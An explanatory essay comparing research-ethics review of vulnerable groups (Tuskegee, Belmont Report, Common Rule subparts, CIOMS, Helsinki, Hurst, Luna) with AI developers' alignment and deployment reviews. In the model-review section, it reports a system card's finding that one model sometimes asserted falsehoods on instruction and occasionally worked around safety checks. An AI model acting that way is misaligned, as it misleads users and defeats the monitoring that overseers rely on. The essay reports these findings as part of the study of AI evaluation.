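# Should AI alignment and deployment reviews protect groups as well as individuals?

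## What ethics committees and AI release reviews do

An ethics committee must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States, it is officially called an institutional review board, or IRB. Companies that develop large AI models also review a model before releasing it. Staff test the model, judge the risks, and decide who may use it and with what restrictions. In both settings, reviewers have to decide whose harm counts. They can consider the individuals whom a study or a model will affect, and they can also ask whether a tribe, a religious minority or the speakers of a language might lose something that a tally of individual injuries would miss. Ethicists have argued over this since the 1990s, mostly about medical research. AI developers now face the same question with much less of a tradition to draw on.

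### How research review began

The Tuskegee syphilis study shaped the American system of research ethics review. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began studying untreated syphilis in Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without it, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the CDC, the federal public health agency. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and offered them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance for taking part. By 1943 penicillin had become the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers still did not offer it. The study continued until 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it and an official panel found it "ethically unjustified".

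Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, as Fikes recounts in *Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment (1932-1972)*. The act created a national commission to identify the principles that should guide research with human subjects, and the commission's Belmont Report came out in April 1979. Codes of research ethics already existed, including the Nuremberg Code, which dates from the trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The commissioners wrote that the rules in such codes sometimes conflict, are hard to interpret and often do not fit complex cases (*Read the Belmont Report*, US Department of Health and Human Services). They wanted principles that reviewers could apply when the rules did not settle a case.

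The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as autonomous agents, able to deliberate about their own goals and act on them, and protecting those with diminished autonomy. These two requirements can conflict. A prisoner should be free to volunteer for a study, but prison conditions may pressure a prisoner into volunteering, and the report leaves this dilemma unresolved. Beneficence means not harming people, and also maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. In the nineteenth century, research subjects were mostly poor patients on hospital wards, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. The report's American example is the Tuskegee study, which used poor Black men to study syphilis, although the disease also affected other groups.

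Groups come up under the principle of justice. The commissioners saw that even when every researcher selects subjects fairly and treats them well, injustice can arise because the burdens of many studies may still fall on the same classes of people. Looking at how one subject fared would not reveal this pattern. But the pattern still concerned what happens to individuals, with classes used to sort them. The Belmont Report briefly mentions risks to "special groups of subjects in society", but the commissioners did not develop the idea.

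### What a committee does with a protocol

A researcher submits a protocol, a document that sets out a study's aim and procedures. Suppose a team wants to test a new blood-pressure drug on patients at a public hospital. The committee first checks the science, since a study based on false assumptions cannot justify any risk. Members then consider the possible harms, judging how likely each one is separately from how bad it would be. The commissioners listed psychological, legal, social and economic harm as well as physical injury. Members also ask whether the team needs human subjects at all and whether another procedure would be safer. They weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to the patients and the knowledge society stands to gain, normally giving special weight to what happens to the patients. The commissioners expected quantitative methods to help only rarely, and asked instead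 for thorough and explicit reasoning.

Under the Belmont Report, consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. The team must tell the patients about the study's purpose, procedures and risks, the alternatives to it, and their right to withdraw at any time. The patients must also understand this, so the team has to fit its explanation to their language and abilities. Nobody may threaten them or tempt them with an excessive reward.

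Finally, the committee examines how participants will be selected, including why the researchers chose this hospital. If they chose it because poor patients are nearby and unlikely to object, while the finished drug will go mainly to better-off people, the committee has good reason to send the protocol back. Research rules also give further protections to vulnerable groups, the classes of people they identify as being at higher risk of being harmed or wronged. According to the handbook chapter *Vulnerability* (2021), the Belmont Report was the first guideline to identify such groups explicitly.

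All this concerns people who enrol, but a study can also hurt people who never did. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, does little for them beyond requiring researchers to report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, tried to fill this gap in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Its examples include the sexual partner of someone testing an experimental contraceptive and a community stigmatised by a study's published findings. The committee recommended that IRBs consider such risks where they exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, but it also wanted limits on this duty because it was aware of complaints about "mission creep". The government had in effect accepted decades earlier that research can harm people who aren't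 its subjects. In 1975, according to the CDC, it extended the health programme for survivors of the Tuskegee study to wives, widows and children.

### How a developer reviews a model

A general-purpose model has no protocol. Its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it, and learns how it behaves largely by testing it.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a targeted evaluation works. Evaluators choose a risk, turn it into something they can observe, measure it, and judge the result against some standard of what is safe enough. Both the choice of risk and the standard depend on values. The paper defines safety evaluation as covering harm to individuals, groups or broader social structures, but the evaluations it surveyed were much narrower. Of the more than 200 collected, all from before mid-December 2023,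 most examined a model's outputs in isolation, and few studied people using a model or its effects on society.

In an alignment review, a developer assesses whether a model behaves according to the values and rules the developer intends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such review. The company's staff ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour, examined training data, monitored the model's use inside the company and tested its honesty. They found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something false, it more often complied when it judged the falsehood to be low in harm. They also caught it working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored. The developer sets the standard for such a review. Anthropic trains Claude toward the values in a document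 it calls a constitution, and a model could fully meet that standard while doing harm that nobody had thought to address in the document.

In a deployment review, the developer decides whether, where and with what safeguards to release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its jump in capabilities, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A developer can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. Fable and Mythos are the same model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, to all users, and required organisations to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

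Outside testers can change what a developer releases. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological misuse, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the public did. As the group recounts in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its surrounding filters switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. The testers told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every one. (Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused all along.)

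The developer reports the results in a system card, a public document that accompanies the release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers training data, biological and cybersecurity capabilities, the model's capacity to improve AI, and safeguards. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from catastrophic risk to the welfare of the model. Anthropic notes in the introduction that "output quality varies by language" and gives results on two multilingual benchmarks near the end.

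### Where the two differ

Ethics committees and AI developers both weigh risks against benefits, but the biggest difference is who bears the risk. A clinical trial has a list of participants. Each of them, or someone entitled to act for them, has been told the risks and agreed, and each can leave. A released model affects millions of people who were never asked, including many who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer runs through it. Users do accept terms of service, but few read them, and the Belmont Report calls for comprehension as well as agreement. Withdrawal doesn't help much either, because people who stop using a model still can't opt out of what employers, schools and neighbours do with it. In research ethics terms, most of the people a release affects are non-subjects, so SACHRP's advice fits AI better than the Common Rule itself does.

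The reviewers differ too. An IRB often belongs to the university or hospital that employs the researchers, which limits its independence, but its members don't run the study and can refuse to let it start. An AI developer usually reviews itself. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outsiders supply evidence, but the company makes the decision. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but then decides more or less by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz still thinks most of these decisions are right. Deciding by feel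 is a worry for a small community, though, because the judgement depends on who makes it and what they think to look for.

Developers could not simply send their releases to the existing ethics committees. The Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and a product launch does not have that purpose. A launch looks more like what the report calls social experimentation. The commissioners declined in a footnote to set policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body.

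### A small language and three ways to review

In a hypothetical case, a language has 40,000 speakers, most of whom also speak the national language. A developer releases a model that answers questions, drafts letters and helps with homework in the small language, with few errors and no insults, but it works better in the national language. So a student writes essays in the national language, a shopkeeper drafts notices in it, and parents who want their child to get the most out of the model start speaking it at home. Thirty years later, few children know the small language, though everyone got decent service and made a sensible choice. A real language would also face other pressures, such as schooling and migration. Was there a harm here that the developer's reviewers should have looked for?

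One view is that reviews should assess only individuals. Reviewers would check whether the model gives users false, insulting or dangerous output, and pass the release if each user fares acceptably. They would not have to define a community or decide who belongs to it. Defenders of this approach can add that if the loss of a language matters, it matters to individuals, such as a grandmother who cannot talk with her grandchildren, and that a thorough reviewer would count her. That is a fair point, but she may never have used the model, and reviewers who examine users' conversations one at a time will miss her.

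Developers can instead assess individuals and report the results by group, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation. An overall average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose that 990,000 users get a correct answer 95% of the time and 10,000 speakers of a minority language only 60% of the time. The overall figure is still 94.65%. Reporting separate figures reveals the gap and is roughly in line with the Belmont principle of justice. But those figures still measure service to individuals. The 40,000 speakers in the invented case get acceptable service, so a report by group would show no problem for them either.

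The most demanding approach is to assess the community itself as well as its members. Reviewers would then need information that no single conversation contains, such as whether children are still learning the language, whether schools and newspapers still use it, and whether the release is likely to speed up a shift away from it that is already under way. They would be looking for collective harm, meaning damage to something a community holds in common. Only this approach has reviewers consider the decline of the language itself. They would have to find out who may speak for 40,000 people who disagree among themselves, and how much of a thirty-year change to attribute to the model. They might also learn that most of the speakers would rather have the model.

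## How research rules define and protect vulnerable groups

AI developers who want to give some groups special attention in a review can look to research ethics committees, which have done this for almost fifty years. The rules list certain groups or describe what makes a person vulnerable. When a protocol involves such people, the committee must take extra steps, such as requiring more safeguards or rejecting a study it would have approved with other participants.

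### The Belmont list

The Belmont Report names racial minorities, economically disadvantaged people, the very sick and people living in institutions as vulnerable groups. The commissioners feared that researchers would keep recruiting these groups because they were close at hand. They wanted the groups protected because of their dependent status and their "frequently compromised capacity for free consent". A nursing home resident, for instance, relies on the staff for food and care, and may not dare to refuse a study that the home's doctor recommends.

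These reasons do not fit everyone on the list. A member of a racial minority who is well paid and has a private doctor depends on researchers no more than anyone else does. Bracken-Roche, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics*, found it unclear which reasons the commissioners meant for which groups. The commissioners may have been thinking of Tuskegee, where the men studied were Black, poor and lacked medical care.

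A team that wants to recruit from a vulnerable group must show that doing so is appropriate. The review committee considers the study's risks, the condition of the people involved and what they might gain. If a study is risky and offers no treatment, the team should first approach people who already bear fewer burdens, unless the research concerns a condition specific to the group. For example, a team testing a new sedative for side effects should recruit healthy adults before patients in a psychiatric hospital, but it could recruit those patients to study the effects of long confinement on sleep.

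### The Common Rule and its 2018 revision

The Common Rule, which dates from 1991, sets the binding requirements and mentions vulnerable subjects in three places. A committee that regularly reviews research with such people must consider adding a member with experience working with them. It must also make sure that researchers select subjects fairly and, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), be "particularly cognizant of the special problems" of research with vulnerable people. If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable, the study must include "additional safeguards" for their rights and welfare. The rule doesn't list these safeguards, but if a study recruits people with early dementia, for example, a committee might want someone outside the research team to check that each person has understood the consent form.

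The revised text, in force since July 2018, narrowed the meaning of vulnerability. Of the three clauses that mention it, only the one on safeguards used to tie it to "coercion or undue influence", and the other two did not specify a kind of vulnerability. All three now use that phrase and give the same examples: children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. The examples no longer include pregnant women or "handicapped" people. They also omit two groups named in the Belmont Report, racial minorities and the very sick, but the list is not exhaustive.

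HHS officials explained that coercion and undue influence affect a person's ability to make an informed decision about taking part, and that the change would show committees which kind of vulnerability to focus on. Hurley, writing for PRIMR (2017), an association for people who work in research oversight, welcomed the removal of pregnant women but worried about what the phrase leaves out. Even when adults are able to consent, researchers can target a group to carry the burdens of research, exploit people with less power, expose people to unusual danger because of their other illnesses, or exclude people because including them is inconvenient.

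Ivor Pritchard, an adviser at the federal office that oversees these rules, had pointed out that committees can still consider such things when they judge whether selection is fair, because they must look at a study's purposes and setting. HHS officials made much the same point, mentioning marginalisation and discrimination. Hurley worried that busy committees would treat the phrase as permission to ignore everything else. Committees would consider some of the omitted dangers anyway, since they always weigh medical risk. But protection against the overuse of a convenient group, the Belmont commissioners' original concern, now depends mostly on how seriously a committee takes the word "equitable" in the clause on selection.

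### Extra rules for pregnant women, prisoners and children

HHS adds three sets of rules, Subparts B, C and D, for research it conducts or supports. They draw on reports by the national commission that also wrote the Belmont Report, according to CHOP Research Institute's *Vulnerable Subjects*. The rules are much more specific than "additional safeguards" and rely heavily on the idea of minimal risk, roughly the risk people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination.

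| | Who it covers | Main limit on research | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpart B | Pregnant women, fetuses and newborns | If neither the woman nor the fetus stands to benefit, the risk to the fetus must be minimal and the knowledge important and unobtainable by other means | The woman consents. If only the fetus stands to benefit, the father must usually consent too |
| Subpart C | Prisoners | The study must belong to a permitted category | The prisoner consents, and parole boards must disregard participation |
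| Subpart D | Children | If the child does not stand to benefit, the risk can be at most slightly above minimal | A parent gives permission, and a child who is old enough must usually agree |

Under Subparts B and D, a committee that cannot approve a study may refer it to the health secretary. After consulting experts and the public, the secretary can allow the study if it addresses a serious problem affecting the health or welfare of the people the subpart covers.

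The Common Rule no longer lists pregnant women among its examples of vulnerable groups, but Subpart B still covers them. HHS (2024) updated the cross-references in Subparts B, C and D to fit the revised Common Rule, and all three were still in place in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online text. Dropping the example is compatible with keeping the subpart, because a pregnant woman can usually decide for herself whether to join a study, and much of Subpart B concerns risk to the fetus, which can't decide.

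The subparts leave a large gap because the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug trials, has no equivalent of Subpart B or C. A company that tests a drug on prisoners without HHS support therefore does not have to follow Subpart C, although an ethics committee must still approve the trial.

### A study in a prison

Suppose a university team with HHS funding wants to test a monthly injection against opioid addiction on 200 volunteers in a state prison. Half would get the injection in the months before their release, and the other half would get only the prison's existing counselling. The purpose clause of HHS's *Subpart C* says that imprisonment may affect a person's ability to make a "truly voluntary and uncoerced decision" about joining. The team must also obey state law, and HHS rules cannot override a state ban on research on prisoners.

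The university then has to check who sits on its ethics committee. Apart from any prisoner members, most of the committee must have no connection with the prison. At least one member must be a prisoner, or someone with the right background to represent prisoners. That member votes on the protocol, but has no authority to accept or refuse the study on the prisoners' behalf.

Next, the committee decides whether the study belongs to one of four permitted categories. Two cover low-risk research on crime, imprisonment and prisons. The third covers conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis or addiction, and HHS must consult experts before such a study can start. The fourth covers practices reasonably likely to improve the participants' own health or well-being. The injection trial could belong to the fourth category, but its comparison group would receive nothing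 new, so HHS would probably have to consult experts in prisons, medicine and ethics and publish a notice before approving it. A company's study that tested a face cream on prisoners because they are easy to find would not fit any of the categories.

The committee must also make several findings about how the team will treat the volunteers:

- The rewards must not be so attractive, by prison standards, that people stop weighing the risks. Forty dollars may be a trivial sum outside and a month's wages inside.
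- The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.
- Neither guards nor other prisoners may interfere with selection. The team must normally choose the comparison group at random from the eligible prisoners.
- The team must explain the study in language the prisoners understand.
- Parole boards must ignore participation, and the team must tell each prisoner so in advance.
- If participants may need care after the study, the team must arrange it, taking into account that some will leave prison sooner than others.

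The ordinary Common Rule criteria apply as well. After the committee approves the trial, the university certifies to HHS that it has met these duties. The team must then wait for HHS to agree that the study belongs to a permitted category.

Nearly all of this demanding procedure concerns the 200 volunteers. If the injection failed, legislators might use the result to cut addiction treatment in every prison in the state. The committee would not have had to consider that possibility, because the Common Rule excludes long-range effects on public policy from the research risks that committees review.

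### Newer guidelines in place of fixed lists

Subpart C covers every prisoner, whether or not that prisoner feels any pressure. Several newer guidelines are meant to be more selective, partly in response to objections to labelling whole groups.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes research ethics guidelines that are used around the world. The 2002 edition defined vulnerability as a "substantial incapacity to protect one's own interests" and listed vulnerable groups. In the 2016 revision, CIOMS stopped labelling entire classes as vulnerable and put more emphasis on the need for a good scientific reason to exclude people (*Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines*, 2016). Under Guideline 15 of the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, which now covers vulnerable persons and groups, a research ethics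 committee is supposed to look at what makes particular people vulnerable, chiefly an inability to protect their own interests or a limited capacity to consent.

In a study that recruits refugees, a refugee who works as a doctor and has secure residence may need no special protection, but someone who arrived last week and believes that an asylum claim depends on pleasing the organisation running the study does. The 2016 guidelines still give refugees, homeless people and people in institutions as examples, so a hurried committee could use those examples as it used the old lists.

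The 2013 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles for medical research, called some groups and individuals "particularly vulnerable". Paragraph 19 of the 2024 version instead refers to individuals, groups and communities in a situation of greater vulnerability, and recognises that the causes may be fixed or may change with circumstances. If such people have distinctive health needs, leaving them out of research can make their disadvantage worse. Researchers must therefore weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion, and give the people they include suitable support and protection.

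Paragraph 20 allows research with people in situations of particular vulnerability only if it responds to their health needs and priorities, and the individual, group or community stands to benefit from the results. Researchers must also show either that the study would be impossible with less vulnerable people or that excluding the more vulnerable would maintain or worsen their disadvantage. Paragraph 17, which applies to all medical research on people, requires researchers to assess the foreseeable risks and burdens to the individuals *and groups* involved.

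CIOMS and the World Medical Association agree that vulnerability depends on circumstances and that exclusion from research can do harm. CIOMS emphasizes that a committee should assess a person's vulnerability rather than assume it from their class, while the Declaration of Helsinki adds that communities can be vulnerable too.

An earlier version of Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research described people with a cognitive impairment or mental illness as "more-than-usually vulnerable" to some kinds of discomfort or stress. The 2025 version, in effect since 23 June 2026, refers instead to participants who "may experience increased risk". It also ends automatic review by a full ethics committee for studies that involve them, so a harmless questionnaire no longer has to go to the full committee merely because of who fills it in. This saves time and removes one reason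 to exclude these people from research, but somebody now has to judge the risk correctly before the full committee sees the study.

### What 79 policy documents contain

Most policies are less refined than these. For *Vulnerability in research ethics* (2025), Grigis, Beretta and colleagues searched existing lists of research standards, two academic databases and Google Scholar for English-language documents on the subject. They included 79 documents, 9 of them international. One author extracted what each said about vulnerability, and two others checked the work.

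Of these, 72 identify vulnerable groups, but only 10 define vulnerability. Twenty list groups without explanation, and children appear most often. Among the 10 definitions, the most common idea is a reduced ability to protect one's own interests. The documents give three kinds of reasons for treating people as vulnerable. Consent-based reasons concern people's ability to decide freely, harm-based reasons concern a higher chance of injury or mistreatment, and justice-based reasons concern disadvantages such as poverty or lack of health care.

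| Reasons given | Documents |
|---|---|
| Consent only | 32 |
| Consent and harm | 21 |
| Consent and justice | 6 |
| Consent, harm and justice | 6 |
| Harm only | 3 |
| Justice only | 0 |
| None | 11 |

In total, 65 documents give a consent-based reason, 30 a harm-based one and 12 a justice-based one. These are not all independent judgments, because many of the documents borrow from the same four sources: the Belmont Report, the Declaration of Helsinki, the CIOMS guidelines and Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for clinical trials. Six repeat the Good Clinical Practice definition word for word. The totals also combine binding laws, professional guidance and a few journal articles. Still, they give a fair idea of what a researcher looking for guidance in English is likely to find.

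The instructions for committees are often vague. The most common provision, found in 35 documents, is that vulnerable people should have special protections, but most of these documents don't specify which. Fewer documents give more practical instructions. Twelve call for a committee member who has worked with vulnerable people or their advocates, and 13 require consent from a guardian or other representative when people cannot consent themselves. Only two documents still provide for excluding vulnerable people outright, in special conditions, while seven require researchers to justify leaving them out.

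Bracken-Roche and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2017, in a much smaller set of 11 major policies from Canada, comparable countries and international bodies. Three of the 11 defined vulnerability or vulnerable subjects. Together the policies named 32 vulnerable groups, or 51 with subgroups included, and the explanation was unclear or missing for more than half of the 32. The two studies cover several of the same policies, including the Belmont Report and the Common Rule, so the later study isn't fully independent confirmation. The later study does show that the practice of listing groups without defining vulnerability extends well beyond a few famous documents.

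### Protecting members and protecting the group

Most of these rules use classes such as "prisoner" or "child" to identify individuals who may need help. When a committee sees one of these words in a protocol, it applies safeguards that concern each participant's consent, risk and care. If all 200 volunteers in the prison trial choose freely and come to no harm, the trial has met the aims of Subpart C, whatever its effect on prisoners in general. Some rules explicitly put the individual first. Under Singapore's guidelines, researchers should respect local customs that let someone else consent on a person's behalf, but they must still get that person's own consent.

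The rules sometimes consider the class itself, usually as a beneficiary. The health secretary may allow an otherwise forbidden study because it could relieve a serious problem affecting children. Subpart C allows research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class. In these cases a benefit to the class helps justify a risk to the participants, but the American rules have no matching step at which harm to the class counts against a study.

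A few documents come closer to protecting groups. Canada's national policy, in the 2014 edition that Bracken-Roche and colleagues studied, describes the least organised communities as the most vulnerable to exploitation. Rules on research with Indigenous peoples often give communities a say of their own. Paragraph 17 of the Declaration of Helsinki requires an assessment of risks to groups, but a researcher could comply by adding up the risks to each member, since the declaration does not explain whether a group can lose something beyond what its members lose.

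An AI developer could copy the basic method by naming groups in advance and requiring extra tests when a release is likely to affect them. The usual consent-based reason for choosing groups, that their members' agreement may be unreliable, would be much less helpful because most people affected by a release never agreed to anything. Children and people with impaired judgement would still need attention as users. To choose the other groups, a developer would have to rely on the harm-based and justice-based reasons, which far fewer of the documents give.

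The 40,000 speakers in the earlier example would probably not be on any of the usual lists of vulnerable groups. Most are competent adults who are free to use the model or not, so a committee applying the Common Rule's definition would have no reason to single them out. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki does recognise vulnerable communities, so a reviewer who borrowed from it could at least raise their case.

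## The case against labelling groups as vulnerable, and the replies

Bioethicists have criticized lists of vulnerable groups for more than twenty years. Their criticism matters to AI developers because copying such a list is the easiest way to include groups in a model review. Levine, Faden and colleagues (2004) set out the main objections in *The limitations of vulnerability as a protection for human research participants*, arguing that the category had become too broad, that it was also too narrow, and that it stereotypes the people in it.

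### Too many people and too few dangers

In 2008 Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, listed the groups that international guidelines called vulnerable. They covered almost everyone, including racial minorities, prisoners, pregnant women, elderly people, the unemployed, nomads, junior members of hierarchies, patients in emergency rooms and healthy volunteers. Critics of an earlier version of the Declaration of Helsinki concluded that nobody can claim special protection if everyone is vulnerable.

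Nearly everyone is vulnerable to something, but the breadth of the category is a problem only when a guideline doesn't specify what people are vulnerable to. Schroeder and Gefenas (2009), in *Vulnerability: Too Vague and Too Broad?*, therefore define vulnerable people as those who face a significant probability of an identifiable harm and substantially lack the ability or means to protect themselves. In research, Schroeder and Gefenas look for four warning signs: a poor balance of risk and benefit, a breach of confidentiality, invalid consent, and no access to the benefits of the research.

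They then compare healthy volunteers in Britain with sex workers in Kenya in two studies. One is an early safety trial of an HIV vaccine, and the other is genetic research on blood that clinics have already taken for health monitoring. They assume that nobody can trace the data back to the participants, which rules out a breach of confidentiality.

| | Early vaccine trial | Research on existing blood samples |
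|---|---|---|
| British volunteers | Poor balance of risk and benefit, invalid consent | Invalid consent |
| Kenyan sex workers | Poor balance of risk and benefit, invalid consent, no access to benefits | Invalid consent, no access to benefits |

Both groups face one more danger in the trial than in the blood study, so a label that ignores which study they are in is misleading. But in both studies the sex workers face one more danger than the volunteers, because they probably couldn't get a vaccine that the research helped to produce. This count is crude because it gives every danger the same weight. Still, the example answers the objection that the label is too broad without abandoning the idea of vulnerable groups.

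Critics who call the category too narrow mean that it covers too few dangers, not too few people. Committees tend to treat vulnerability as a problem with consent, but a better consent form does nothing about a dangerous protocol, a researcher with a conflict of interest or a badly run institution, as Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) note in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*. Carol Levine complained in *Group questions value of vulnerability designation* (2005) that many review boards ensure consent but don't ask what special risks the protocol poses and whether those are acceptable. The objection applies even more to the revised Common Rule, which ties vulnerability to coercion and undue influence, both problems with consent.

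Levine's group wanted committees to give some studies "special scrutiny", whoever takes part. A study would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

- It is among the first to try a scientific advance in people, especially if the intervention is new or irreversible.
- It carries a known or credible risk of significant harm, with no prospect of a direct medical benefit to offset it.
- It raises ethical questions about design or conduct on which there is no consensus.

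This would protect people whom no list mentions. Reviewers would still have to consider who the participants are, as Levine intended. Some readers thought the group wanted to end special protections. Levine denied this, supported the existing rules for children and asked for clearer ones on people with diminished mental capacity.

### Stereotyping

Two people in the same "vulnerable" population may differ greatly in how well they understand a study and how freely they can refuse it. Schroeder and Gefenas borrow an example from David Resnik: a rule that treats all participants in developing countries as vulnerable puts a white businessman in a South African city in the same class as a Black woman in an Ethiopian village. The businessman gets protection he doesn't need. The villager may fare worse, because officials who believe a whole group can't look after itself can use that belief to justify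 making decisions for its members.

How much damage a label does depends on how a committee uses it. Suppose a protocol recruits people over 80. The committee can ask whether the consent form is in large print without insulting anyone. But if it demands a signature from each participant's son or daughter, it assumes, before assessing anyone, that old people can't make their own decisions. The objection therefore counts against treating group membership as proof of incapacity, and much less against treating it as a reason to check.

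### What exclusion cost pregnant women

Protection can also do harm by keeping people out of research, and pregnancy is the best-documented case. *Restoring balance* (2012), a panel's consensus statement on this problem, warns that well-meant efforts to protect vulnerable people and communities may create new harms.

Regulators began to class pregnant women as vulnerable after disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. They wanted to protect the fetus, but the label also suggested that pregnancy impairs a woman's judgement, an idea that bioethicists have since rejected. *Bridging disciplinary siloes* (Shankar, Hazfiarini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 188 papers on the subject, found that this view of vulnerability deterred research, partly because researchers had trouble getting ethics approval.

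The resulting gap in knowledge is large. Only 4% of clinical trials worldwide over the past decade allowed pregnant women to take part, according to *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety*. Fewer than 20% of the labels for drugs newly approved in the United States between 2010 and 2019 included human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding. *Accelerating drug discovery for pregnant and lactating women living with HIV* (Hoffman, Mngqibisa and colleagues, 2021) puts the delay between the licensing of HIV drugs and any data in pregnancy at about six years. Yet in a survey of more than 1,200 women, 79% took at least one medicine while pregnant. More than a third of those who stopped a medicine or lowered or missed a dose did so without advice from a health professional. Keeping pregnant women out of trials moved the risk of untested drugs from trials, where researchers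 watch for side effects, to ordinary medical care.

Some of these exclusions were reasonable. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* covers 75 trials, of which 57 excluded pregnant patients. The reviewers judged 19 of those exclusions strongly justified, 19 potentially justified and 19 poorly justified.

It is also unclear how much the label contributes to pregnant women's exclusion from trials. Shankar and colleagues found several other causes. Drug companies see pregnancy as a small market and fear lawsuits over injured babies, in which American damages have reached $110 million. Animal studies of effects on reproduction often finish only after the main human trials. CIOMS and the US government have stopped treating pregnancy as a vulnerability in itself, but evaluations of American trials suggest little progress towards including pregnant women.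 Shankar and colleagues think the old perception persists despite the new rules. They may be right, but a company worried about damages on that scale would have excluded pregnant women even if the rules had not classed them as vulnerable.

The pregnancy case also shows a weakness in reviewing individuals alone. A committee may be right to keep a pregnant woman out of a risky trial, but when hundreds of committees do the same, doctors have no trial evidence to guide them when they treat pregnant patients. Burrow, Hinton and Clarke (2025) argue in *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials?* that exclusion sometimes protects the individual but harms the population. So the most damaging evidence against group labels comes from looking at how a group fared across many studies.

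### Hurst's definition

*Ethical aspects of vulnerability in research* quotes Hurst's 2008 proposal to define vulnerability as an "identifiably increased likelihood of incurring additional or greater wrong".

A wrong is different from a harm. A careful surgeon whose patient agreed to an operation and then had bad luck has harmed the patient without wronging anyone. A researcher who reads private medical records without permission has wronged the patients even if no harm results. In Hurst's view, people are wronged when others fail to give fair consideration to a morally protected interest, such as confidentiality or control over one's own body. The word "identifiably" also matters, because a committee must be able to tell who is at greater risk than others, and of what. The World Medical Association added similar language to the Declaration of Helsinki in its 2013 revision, which stated that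 particularly vulnerable people may have "an increased likelihood of being wronged or of incurring additional harm" (*Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*).

Hurst (2015), in *Clarifying Vulnerability*, compares the committee's task to a diagnosis. Members list the wrongs that could occur in a study, work out who is more likely than others to suffer each one and why, design safeguards to match, and decide who is responsible for them. Hurst's example is research in an emergency room. The patients may be healthy, educated adults whom few would call vulnerable, but they are at increased risk of entering a study without proper consent because they have little time to think and are in no state to weigh a consent form. Researchers can at first seek consent only for the part of the study that can't wait, and ask about the rest once the patient has recovered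 enough to decide. A clinician with no connection to the study can also have the power to veto a patient's enrolment. Some people will still enter a study they would have refused, but Hurst accepts that a committee might approve it if the research is important enough.

People who use this method have to agree on which interests morality protects. Hurst thinks they largely agree in research but less so in health care. For AI models there is no settled list. Hurst's proposed interests for patients include "communal belonging", which a reviewer of the small-language case would want to include. This is an interest of individuals, but they can lose that belonging through what happens to their community. A developer who left it off the list would not look for people at risk of losing it.

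### Luna's layers

Florencia Luna, an Argentine philosopher, objects to labelling itself, because a label stays with a person in every situation. In 2009 she proposed speaking of layers of vulnerability instead. A person can have several layers at once, and can gain or lose them as circumstances change. On this view, women may be vulnerable because of particular conditions, but not by nature (*A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics*).

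Luna later added that a layer can lie dormant until something triggers it, and that one layer can set off others in a "cascade". A committee should therefore ask what layers the participants have, what in the study might trigger them, how likely that is and how bad the result would be. It should deal with the most serious layers first, including those that could start a cascade (*Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities*).

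In an invented case, a hotel cleaner is three months pregnant, reads the local language poorly, and has a residence permit that depends on her job. At a clinic, university researchers ask her, through an interpreter, for an extra tube of blood and some answers about her diet. They won't share her name with anyone, and her care stays the same if she refuses. Her pregnancy adds almost no risk here, the interpreter solves the language problem, and the study doesn't affect her permit, so she needs little protection beyond what every participant gets.

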